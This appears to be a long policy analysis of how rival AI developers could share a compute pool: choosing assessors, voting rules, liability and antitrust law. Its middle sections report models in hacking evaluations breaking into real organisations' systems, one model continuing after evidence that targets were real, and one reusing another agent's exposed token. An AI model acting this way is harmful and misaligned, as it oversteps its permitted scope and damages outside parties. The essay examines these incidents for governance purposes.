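The three said OpenAI dismissed them on pretexts. Balesni wrote that the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Korbak wrote that the only reason the company gave him was the way he communicated with METR, and that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

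OpenAI denied punishing the three fired employees for raising concerns. It said that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also said it agreed with their recommendations and was still committed to outside evaluators. METR declined to comment on the dismissals, and none of the three responded to NPR's interview requests, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

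The public evidence isn't enough to decide between these accounts, because OpenAI hasn't published the details of the violations and the former employees say they never received them. Either way, employees now have a reason to tell assessors as little as possible. The pool's members could reduce that risk by listing in writing what staff may discuss and by having someone outside the company review any dismissal connected with an assessment. More than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking for broader measures, including full independence, wide access, and protection for auditors against company retaliation.

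### Who chooses and pays the assessor?

Donors support METR's work, and it accepts no payment for its assessments. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free model access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer therefore can't pressure METR by withholding fees, but it can withdraw this access, which METR would find hard to replace.

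METR is partly independent of that pressure because it also tests models after release without the developer's help. It has tested several models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba (the maker of Qwen) this way, but it can't study an unreleased model or a company's monitoring without the developer's help.

Commercial assessors may have more to lose. thezvi sees Goodfire's work for OpenAI as much like contract work, since it is meant mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Faculty belongs to a consulting group that could hope to sell other services to the companies Faculty assesses. These ties don't show that an assessment is biased, but readers should know about them before relying on one.

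The members of a pool could pay the assessor from a common fund. If the assessor cost $3 million a year and members contributed in proportion to their accelerators, A would pay $1.8 million, B $900,000 and C $300,000. A would still have too much influence over the assessor if it could stop paying after a bad report. The members could prevent this by paying for a full term in advance and requiring all three to agree before dismissing the assessor early, although one satisfied member could then block the dismissal of an assessor that was doing poor work.

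The 500 accelerators that the members might reserve for testing would be worth more than the fee. At $5 an hour each, they would be worth about $21.9 million a year. If A could take back its 300 whenever it disliked a result, it would have more power over the assessor than paying the fee would give it. The reserve would therefore need the same fixed term as the contract.

The choice of assessor is harder to share fairly. Anthropic and OpenAI currently pick their own assessors, and the accord lets its signatories do the same. If A chose the assessor for C, C might fear that the assessor would pass on C's secrets, but if C chose its own, A might fear that the test would be too easy. The members could each propose several candidates and strike out any they distrusted, or they could let an outside organisation appoint the assessor, perhaps the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic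 are planning.

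## What happens when members accept different risks?

Members can trust the same assessor and still disagree about what to do with its findings. Suppose tests suggest that C's unreleased model could break into well-defended computer systems. C may want to keep training it behind stronger barriers, while A would stop until it understood the model better. A and C differ in risk appetite, the amount of risk each will accept for the same benefit.

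### Would the developers' own policies keep a dangerous model out?

Most leading developers publish a safety policy with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. The thresholds for hacking matter most to a pool, because a model that can hack other systems may also be able to escape the one it runs on.

Under OpenAI's two-level *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". In September 2026, OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at the Critical level for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

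These thresholds require machines to be secure enough, regardless of who owns them, and some of OpenAI's own weren't. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August a significant number of Astra jobs were still on hold because they hadn't moved to environments that met its new standard. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company held that frontier training should have no live internet access, and it had cut its research clusters off from the internet. A rival could in principle do the same with its data centre, but isolating a federated pool would be harder because jobs and results have to travel between its sites.

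Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks every organisation that tests the company's pre-release models with reduced hacking safeguards to use a sealed environment that has no internet access by default. The environment's only outside connection is to the model's API, so the tester's machines hold the simulated targets and the model's tools but not its weights. The tester therefore can't copy the weights, but it could still make a mistake that lets the model's actions affect the real world.

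METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve developers' policies, including whether each one set conditions for stopping development when safeguards fell short. Anthropic and Meta have since replaced the versions METR compared.

| Developer | What triggers stronger safeguards | Conditions for halting development | Outside testing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High and Critical levels of ability | Yes | By Irregular and AISI |
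| Anthropic | Capability thresholds | Yes, in the older version | By Irregular and AISI |
| Google DeepMind | Levels at which an unprotected model "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" | Yes | By Irregular |
| Meta | Whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack | Yes, in the older version | By Irregular |
| xAI | Numerical thresholds that it "may utilize" | Only for halting deployment | No case involving Irregular reported |

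On METR's reading, xAI's policy could lead it to withhold a model's release while continuing to train it, whereas Google's could require it to stop training as well. If both companies belonged to a pool, each could follow its own policy and they would still disagree about whether a training job should run. Meta now decides on releases under its newer Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* describes that process and how the company protects the model's weights.

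One member's choice can also change another's policy. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the current framework, says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", as quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). In a pool, a careless release by C could therefore give another member grounds to relax its own requirements. OpenAI's framework may soon change, since the company said in August that it was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

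### Four developers, one faulty test environment

Irregular, a cybersecurity company in Tel Aviv, tests models' hacking abilities for several competing developers. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered real organisations' systems during tests in its environments. The models' task was to find hidden information inside a simulated network, and the developers hadn't meant them to reach the internet.

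| Developer | Made public | What the models did | The developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three models entered three organisations' systems | A "misunderstanding" with Irregular |
| OpenAI | 4 August | Models entered a real website that shared the fictional target's name | A misconfigured test environment |
| Meta | 5 August | Muse Spark 1.1 entered one company's systems | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
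| Google | 18 September | Gemini entered three companies' systems in May | Gemini believed that they were part of the test |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which led to a break-in. All three incidents involved Irregular. In the most serious, Claude reached a database and several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. In another, harmful software that Claude published ran on 15 outside systems.

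The models behaved differently once they had evidence that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all, and an internal research model stopped. Google said Gemini stopped in all three of its cases, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. A pool that hosted such tests would have to plan for models that continue despite evidence that the targets are real.

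### Who took the blame, and what changed

Meta attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular. *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reported Irregular's reply that this was the "exact same" problem Anthropic had already disclosed. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) nevertheless questioned Meta's own safeguards, including how the company authorised reduced guardrails for the test.

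Anthropic spread the responsibility more widely, saying that both companies could have checked the internet connection beforehand and watched the logs, but that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* blames "human oversight" for the choice of a fictional name that matched a real domain. It adds that such tests usually have a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time for a second look.

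Irregular traces its customers' disclosures to a single test scenario, but Anthropic says its three incidents each involved a different scenario, so the cause may not be as simple as Irregular suggests. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. It didn't specify how many had occurred in total, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

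The dates are discouraging for anyone planning a shared testing service. Anthropic's earliest incident was in April, and nobody noticed until July. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which prompted Anthropic to begin its review two days later. Anthropic told Irregular its findings on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about the related problem on 29 July. The fault had affected several competitors, but each could see only its own test records. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion.

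The developers also disagreed about what the public should know. Google learned of its cases in late July but confirmed them only after a newspaper report in September. The company said it hadn't needed to announce them because its safety checks had worked, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

Anthropic's conditions for outside testers are the most detailed change so far. Testers must verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and confirm that each challenge has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target tends to look elsewhere. They must also monitor each run live and end it if the model goes out of bounds. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that it has no access. Irregular has expanded its manual review of runs and plans to recheck fictional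 names before each use. OpenAI said it would review its rules for outside testing, and Google worked with Irregular on changes to its process.

The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* suggests another change that would suit a pool. Testing contracts tend to cover a single engagement, so a customer may have no way to learn months later that its runs used a faulty setup. A pool's operator could record which version of the test environment each job used. If C found a fault in version 12, the operator could tell A and B within minutes which of their jobs had used it, without inspecting the jobs' contents.

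In a separate case, AISI was testing models from two developers and had deliberately left internet access on so that they could download tools. OpenAI reports that its model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reused an access token that the other developer's agent had left in public view. Neither company had arranged this, and separate partitions for the two models wouldn't have prevented it, because the token was outside both.

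### What happens when one member stops

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the suspicious records. It restarted the internal tests after adding new controls, and the external ones under its new conditions. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on its unreleased models for several weeks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and in mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold. In November it said it was also holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

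Each company paused alone, and its rivals could carry on. Anthropic distinguishes this from pacing across the whole field, which it says would need coordination between government and industry.

When one member of a pool pauses, the others can use its machines. Suppose A stops all its work for two weeks because its new model has behaved dangerously. Under weighted max-min sharing, B's allocation could rise from 3,000 accelerators to 7,500 and C's from 1,000 to 2,500, two and a half times their usual amounts. Knowing that a pause would delay its own work and give its rivals more computing, A might persuade itself that the model's behaviour was not serious enough to justify one.

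The pool could instead leave A's machines idle, which would waste just over two million accelerator-hours, worth about $10 million at $5 an hour. Or it could lend them out and give A credits to catch up later. Without a limit on daily repayment, A could then take all 10,000 accelerators for three weeks, forcing B and C to stop work because A had been cautious.

The machines might be better used for safety testing. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved jobs to its more secure environments. The members could agree to reserve any capacity freed by a safety pause for safety and alignment work. B and C would then gain less commercially from A's caution, although they could still relabel ordinary work as testing.

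If A pauses because of a problem with its own model, B and C may not need to stop, but they probably should if A has found a fault in the shared software. In that case, A should tell them the same day. A might hesitate because a warning would reveal that it was in trouble. The operator could pass on the warning without naming A, although with only three members, the others might guess from the drop in A's jobs.

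### How many members should have to approve a job?

The members could vote on risky jobs. Suppose each of the three wrongly approves 10 per cent of dangerous jobs, and their mistakes are independent. The 10 per cent figure is invented, but it is enough to compare the rules.

If any one member may approve a job, a dangerous one gets through unless all three refuse it. Each refuses with probability 0.9, so the chance of a wrong approval is:

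1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or 27.1 per cent

If a majority must approve, at least two members have to make the mistake:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8 per cent

If all three must approve, the chance is 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent.

Members can also wrongly refuse safe jobs. If each does so 10 per cent of the time, the same figures appear in reverse. Unanimity now does worst, because a single mistaken refusal blocks the job.

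| Rule | Dangerous job approved | Safe job blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one member may approve | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Majority of members | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Majority of votes, weighted by contribution | 10% | 10% |
| Two-thirds of votes, weighted by contribution | 1.9% | 10.9% |

Weighting votes by contribution makes the simple majority much worse. Since A's 60 per cent decides every vote, the pool makes as many mistakes as A does. Under a two-thirds requirement, A would need support from B or C but would still have a veto, which explains why that rule blocks so many safe jobs.

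Suppose the pool considers 1,000 jobs a year, of which ten are dangerous. Requiring unanimous approval would, on average, let through 0.01 dangerous jobs a year and block 268 safe ones. Majority voting would let through 0.28 dangerous jobs and block 28 safe ones. Requiring only one member's approval would let through 2.7 dangerous jobs and block one safe one.

These figures imply that majority voting is the best of the three rules when a dangerous approval does between 11 and 891 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked safe job. The pool should let any one member approve a job below that range and require unanimity above it. A blocked evaluation might delay C by a few days, while a model that escapes into outside systems could do far more than 891 times as much damage. Members could therefore require unanimity for the few jobs that could cause such damage and let each other run everything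 else without a vote.

### The unilateralist's curse

When any one member may act alone, the most optimistic one decides. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their account, it can arise even when nobody is reckless or selfish, because each person's estimate of whether an action would do more good than harm contains some error. A harmful action goes ahead as soon as one person overestimates its value by enough to think it beneficial.

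Suppose a training run would really do $10 million more harm than good. A estimates the net harm at $15 million and B at $8 million, but C estimates a net benefit of $3 million and runs the job. The average of their estimates is a net harm of about $6.7 million, so the members would have refused the job if they had compared figures first.

The danger grows with the size of the group. If each member independently has a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly approving a dangerous job, the chance that at least one approves it is 27 per cent for three members, 41 per cent for five and 65 per cent for ten.

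A federated pool can produce this result even though nobody chose a rule that one host's approval is enough. Each contributor decides which outside jobs its machines will accept, so C can offer a dangerous job to A, then to B, and needs only one of them to say yes. A could refuse every such job and still suffer some of the damage when B accepts one.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position give weight to what the others would decide instead of acting on their own judgement. In the pool, C would treat A's and B's refusals as evidence that it had missed something. C might object that it knows its own model best, and sometimes it would be right. Rivals may also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. Conformity works best when members explain their estimates, which here could mean revealing how the model works.

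### When everyone makes the same mistake

The low error rates for majority voting and unanimity depend on members' errors being independent. The members of a pool would probably use the same assessor, the same test environment and similar methods, so they could easily make the same mistakes.

Suppose a fault in the shared test hides the danger in 5 per cent of dangerous jobs, and all three members approve those jobs. Each member independently approves about 5.3 per cent of the other dangerous jobs by mistake, so each still wrongly approves 10 per cent of dangerous jobs overall.

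| Rule | Dangerous job approved, independent mistakes | Dangerous job approved, partly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Any one member may approve | 27.1% | 19.2% |
| Majority of members | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 5.0% |

Requiring unanimity now lets through fifty times as many dangerous jobs as before and does barely better than requiring a majority. It would still block many safe jobs.

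The Irregular incidents are an example of a shared mistake. If the four developers had voted in June on whether Irregular's tests were safe to run, all four might well have said yes, because they had the same incorrect belief about the internet connection. Adding a fifth customer to the vote wouldn't have helped, because someone had to check the connection to discover the mistake.

A second assessor with its own tools would make the assessors' errors more independent but would cost more, so the members could use one only for the most dangerous jobs. They could also have the second assessor work without seeing the first one's results.

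Commercial pressure is another reason votes may not be independent. If A and B are both about to launch products, each may want the pool to accept risky work that week. Votes can also be dishonest, which the 10 per cent error rate doesn't account for. B might vote against a job it believes is safe because the job would help C catch up.

### Risks that cross the partitions

Partitioned access seems to avoid these arguments because each member approves only the jobs in its own part. This works when the member also bears the consequences, as when a failed training run on C's 1,000 accelerators wastes only C's money.

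An escaped model is different because it can harm more than the member that ran it. Suppose a job would earn C $2 million but has a 1 per cent chance of letting a model escape and cause $600 million of damage to the pool and outsiders. C expects to bear a tenth of that damage.

| | C | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the job | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected damage | $0.6 million | $6 million |
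| Expected result | $1.4 million gain | $4 million loss |

C would run the job, and its arithmetic would be correct from its own point of view. A and B would have no vote.

Partitions can also fail in hardware or software. During the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models exploited weaknesses in infrastructure that different parts of the company shared, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In response, OpenAI removed some shared services and separated higher-risk work from its other networks. Tenants in a pool might share a login system, a software store or a network switch, any of which could connect C's partition to A's.

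Some damage would spread without any technical link. If C's model attacked a hospital from the pool's address, investigators might ask the operator to shut down the whole site while they preserved the evidence, which would stop A's jobs too.

### What the members could agree in advance

Common minimum rules would limit how much one member's risk-taking could expose the others. Members could start with the ten voluntary practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The agencies advise developers to restrict agents to an approved list of network connections, limit communication between agents, and build ways to stop them quickly. They also tell developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary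 SI incident practices*, senior leaders should be satisfied with the risks before a run starts or resumes, and staff should check that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents.

The objection to a common minimum is that the least cautious member has the most influence over it. If C won't join a pool with strict rules, A and B have to weaken the rules or do without C. The agencies also let developers set their own criteria for how severe an incident is, so two members could follow the same practice and disagree about whether to stop. The law doesn't settle such disagreements either. California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk, but each developer writes its own, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

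If partitions could have different rules, a cautious member could set stricter ones for its own. A could require live monitoring of every agent on its machines while B and C met only the minimum. But OpenAI estimates that its own monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the inference it monitors. At that rate, C's evaluation of 240,000 accelerator-hours would need another 48,000 if it ran on A's machines. C would therefore have good reason to send the job to B, and the riskiest jobs would collect in the partition with the weakest rules. The members could prevent this by requiring monitoring for any model above a certain threshold, wherever it ran, but they would have to agree on the threshold.

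A veto would protect a member that expects another member's job to harm it, but a rival could use it to delay a launch. A landlord already has a similar power if it can reclaim its machines when it finds harm, as SpaceX reportedly can from Anthropic. A short emergency stop would be harder to abuse. OpenAI expects its staff to pause a job if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The pool's operator could have the same power, and a member could ask it to stop another's job for up to 48 hours while an assessor investigated. If the assessor found no danger, the member that requested the stop would have to replace the lost computing time. This would discourage abuse, but it might also discourage members from raising honest but uncertain concerns.

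Insurance could make C take account of the damage it would cause to others. An insurer that priced the job in the example correctly would charge at least $6 million, more than the $2 million C would earn, so C would drop the job. A single premium for the whole pool, divided by contribution, wouldn't have this effect, because C would pay only a tenth of the extra cost. The premium has to reflect the particular job, so the insurer would need to know a good deal about a model that C wants to keep secret. Insurers also have little experience of such losses to base a price on. One fault can produce several claims at once, as in the Irregular cases, so an insurer that covered all the developers might face every claim in the same month.

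Liability shares determine who pays when something goes wrong. If the members divided the $600 million by contribution, A would pay $360 million, B $180 million and C $60 million. This is simple, but A would pay most of the cost of C's decision, and C would have the same incentive to take risks as before. If the member that ran the job pays everything, C has a reason to be careful, but members may argue for years about the cause. In Irregular's case, the host left internet access on, and the developer had removed safeguards and told the model it had no access. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) noted in August that significant questions about legal liability for those incidents remained unanswered.

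The members could assign responsibilities before any job runs. The operator would pay if it failed to provide the isolation it had promised, and C would pay if its model escaped from an environment that met the agreed standard. They would also need a fixed split for when both had failed, and records that show who had failed. Even then, C might not have the money. A year's use of its 1,000 accelerators is worth about $44 million at $5 an hour, so if the others seized all of it, they would recover only about 7 per cent of the loss.

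## Can competitors lawfully run a pool together, and who would control it?

Any rule that A, B and C write for using their machines is an agreement between competitors, so competition law limits what it can contain. Rivals can usually share machines and safety findings if they don't discuss prices or launch plans. They take a much bigger legal risk if they agree to hold back computing power, even for safety.

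### Joint research and agreements to restrict output

The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal in themselves, or per se, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. A company can't excuse such an agreement by showing that it meant well. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

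If A, B and C built a laboratory together for testing models, a court would ask what the laboratory achieves and whether they could have achieved it with less harm to competition. If they instead agreed to leave a fifth of their accelerators idle to keep rental prices high, the court could condemn the agreement without asking either question.

A safety motive may not be much of a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society forbade engineers to compete on price and defended the ban by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing made them careless would be making a similar argument.

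Their lawyers could reply that pausing one dangerous training run is much narrower than banning price competition across a profession. That argument might persuade a court, but the government can prosecute managers as well as companies for serious offences, and a customer or competitor that wins a private case can usually collect three times its losses.

Courts are more lenient towards a restriction that a lawful joint project needs in order to work. The pool could probably require a dangerous model to pass a test before it ran on the shared machines, since an escape would harm every member. If A, B and C also promised not to train such models in their own data centres, that promise would be harder to defend because it would restrict work outside the pool.

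### What a research venture gains by registering

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 to make companies less afraid of doing research together. In 1993, Congress extended the law to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. In 2004, it extended the law to standards organisations.

Under the act, courts must judge a qualifying venture by the rule of reason. If the members also notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful private plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, plus interest and costs. A small developer that proved the pool had cost it $50 million would then get about $50 million instead of $150 million. The government can still sue, because notifying the agencies doesn't mean they have approved the venture.

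The act covers research, testing and production, and the facilities they require. It doesn't cover exchanges of prices, costs or sales figures that the venture doesn't reasonably need, and it mostly excludes joint marketing. A pool for joint safety research would fit well. Coverage is less clear for a pool in which each member secretly trained its own product, because the members would be sharing a facility more than a research project.

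When a venture registers, the government also publishes the members' names and the venture's general purpose in the Federal Register, its official journal. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes standard speed tests for AI hardware, has registered. Its members include companies that compete to sell that hardware.

### What happened to the official guidance

For 24 years, companies could also consult the collaboration guidelines that the FTC and the Justice Department published in 2000. These included "safety zones", within which the agencies would rarely object. One covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20 per cent of each affected market. Another covered research collaborations if at least three independent competitors outside the collaboration could do comparable research. If six developers were capable of frontier work, a research pool could have included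 at most three of them and still qualified.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. They said the document no longer reflected the case law and didn't address newer technologies, including AI. They published no replacement at the time and told companies to consult the statutes and court decisions. Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chair, was one of two commissioners who voted against the withdrawal.

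The withdrawal didn't change the law, but it removed the figures that lawyers had used to reassure their clients. A, B and C could still describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. They would have to ask before starting, and the department normally publishes its answer. The letter wouldn't prevent a competitor from suing.

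### The European rules

The European Union gives joint research a clearer exemption. Article 101 of its main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, but allows some that improve products or technology and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066 exempts categories of research agreement, so companies that meet its conditions don't have to justify each agreement separately.

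Competitors qualify for the exemption if their combined share of the relevant markets is no more than 25 per cent when they sign. They must normally give every member full access to the final results. They lose the exemption if the agreement stops a member from doing its own research in the same field after the joint work ends. They also lose it if the agreement limits output or sales, apart from some production targets for goods they make together. Companies above 25 per cent can still cooperate, but have to assess their agreement individually.

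The access condition could be awkward for a joint AI project. If A contributed most of the machines, it might want to keep the best results for itself, which the exemption wouldn't normally allow. The condition would matter less if the members shared only machines and kept their research separate, but then they might not have a research agreement.

Lawful joint research can turn into a cartel, as it did among German carmakers. BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group held meetings on a technology that cleans diesel emissions with a liquid called AdBlue. In 2021 the European Commission found that they had also agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and had avoided competing to clean emissions better than the law required. It fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total, but did not fine Daimler, which had revealed the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of their other cooperation,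 such as jointly developing software to control the dose.

Unlike the carmakers, who held back an improvement that would have helped the public, AI developers might hold back something dangerous, which could help them justify a pause. But they would have to show that the danger was real and that the pause was no longer or broader than necessary.

### Three things a pool might do

| What the members do | United States | European Union |
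|---|---|---|
| Run jobs on each other's machines | Rule of reason, with lower damages if the venture qualifies and registers | Exempt for qualifying joint research, otherwise an individual assessment |
| Share safety test results | Rule of reason, with little risk if they leave out commercial plans | Usually acceptable on the same condition |
| Agree to withhold capacity | Possibly illegal in itself | A serious restriction that they would have to justify |

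Sharing machines becomes riskier as members learn more about each other's businesses. To schedule jobs, the operator needs to know how much computing each member expects to use next month. If members saw each other's forecasts, they could work out who would be short of capacity and raise their prices together. A neutral operator that kept these forecasts confidential would therefore protect competition as well as trade secrets.

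Test results are easier to share. If C found that its model could disable a monitoring program, it could warn A and B and describe the test. It shouldn't add that it plans to postpone its launch until March and would like them to wait too. Each company could then decide to pause. Competition law allows rivals to make the same decision independently, although a court might examine their messages for signs of an agreement.

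Agreements to withhold capacity carry the most legal risk, and some of the most ambitious safety proposals involve them. If the leading developers promised each other to move half their accelerators from building stronger models to safety research, they would be limiting what they produced. If Congress ordered the same change, the companies could comply without a private agreement, and they could lobby for the law together.

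The Defense Production Act, which gives the US government powers over industry in emergencies, offers another route. Section 708 lets companies make a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises, and use it as a defence in an antitrust case. The attorney general must first find that a less restrictive agreement couldn't reasonably achieve the same purpose. In 2020, the government used this process to let suppliers of medical equipment coordinate during the Covid-19 pandemic. It would have to justify an agreement among AI developers in a similar way.

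### Do AI developers need a waiver?

In September 2026 the developers disagreed publicly about whether existing law was enough. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for a narrow waiver so that rivals could coordinate on safety without being accused of collusion. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, called a waiver unnecessary. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

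Lehane's position is reasonable for sharing test methods and warnings, which rivals can mostly do already. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without a waiver. Amodei's position is reasonable for an agreement to slow down, because the engineers' case makes the legal risk hard to dismiss.

Ferguson and Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, warned that large developers could use safety rules to keep out smaller firms. Gomez accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

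Gomez has a commercial interest in the answer, but his worry is reasonable. Suppose A, B and C agree that nobody should release a model without a test that costs $20 million. A might spend that in an afternoon, while a start-up with $30 million would have to spend two-thirds of its money. The rule could make models safer and protect A from a competitor. A regulator would want to know whether a cheaper test would find the same dangers.

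### What the Banks–Schiff bill would allow

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a waiver that would cover some shared computing. Under the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026), companies could exchange information or "assistance", which includes hardware and staff, to deal with defined AI security risks. The risks include foreign theft of a model, help from AI with biological or cyber weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, and AI that escapes human control.

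A could therefore lend C accelerators to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The exemption requires an "exclusive purpose", meaning that at most an insubstantial part of the action may serve another purpose. C would also need reasonable internal controls to prevent other uses. The 500 accelerators the members might reserve for safety tests could qualify, but the other 9,500 probably couldn't if the members used them for ordinary products.

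Even the reserve might cause arguments. If C tested its model for dangerous programming skills and its sales staff then used the scores to advertise the model, a competitor could argue that the test had a substantial commercial purpose. The exemption is an affirmative defence, so C would have to prove otherwise.

A separate provision would let companies agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing or release of AI to reduce these risks. They would first have to send the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they wouldn't have to wait for approval. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove their purpose, or if their agreement was reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall, for example by letting a careless developer take the lead while three careful ones paused.

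The notice would stay secret, unlike the registration of a research venture. Secrecy would protect details of a dangerous flaw, but a smaller developer might never learn that its larger rivals had made an agreement that affected it. The developer could still sue over conduct outside the exemption, but would have trouble doing so without knowing what its rivals had agreed.

When they announced the bill, its sponsors emphasised Chinese espionage and "distillation", in which someone trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers. They said the bill explicitly prohibited price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, 2026). In the bill's text, however, those prohibitions apply only to the provision on sharing information and assistance. The provision on delays relies instead on the requirement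 that companies act exclusively to reduce security risks. The bill would be clearer if it applied the prohibitions to both provisions.

The announcement quoted support from Google, the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, among others, but didn't mention agreements to delay AI. Some of these supporters may have been thinking mainly of espionage, so their support isn't good evidence that they agree about coordinated pauses.

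### Three versions and no clear outcome

The proposal changed as it moved through Congress. In June, Representative Bob Latta offered a House version as an amendment to defence legislation. Under Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), companies would notify the FTC as well as the attorney general before coordinating a delay. The companies would lose their immunity if either one determined that they weren't acting in good faith.

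Schiff and Banks submitted a Senate amendment on 13 July that dropped the FTC's role. According to the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026), the Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which left it available for later consideration without a vote. The amendment protected the exchange of information or assistance to coordinate a delay. The separate bill, introduced ten days later, went further by explicitly protecting agreements to delay. It also defined some of the risks more narrowly. For instance, self-improving AI had to create a "substantial" risk of serious harm instead of a "reasonable" one.

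The bill S. 5105 was introduced on 23 July, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). The last action listed in PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) is referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

The defence bill offered a faster route because Congress passes one every year. Gold (2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. The article's title, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, uses the word "sought", which suggests that the exemption didn't survive later negotiations. Unless Congress enacts some version, developers will have to rely on existing law.

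### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI without a waiver or government oversight. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. In July 2026 he called for an American body to test the most powerful systems before release, and said industry should provide most of the money, including for the computing needed for large-scale testing.

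Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. 李 reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the plan. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

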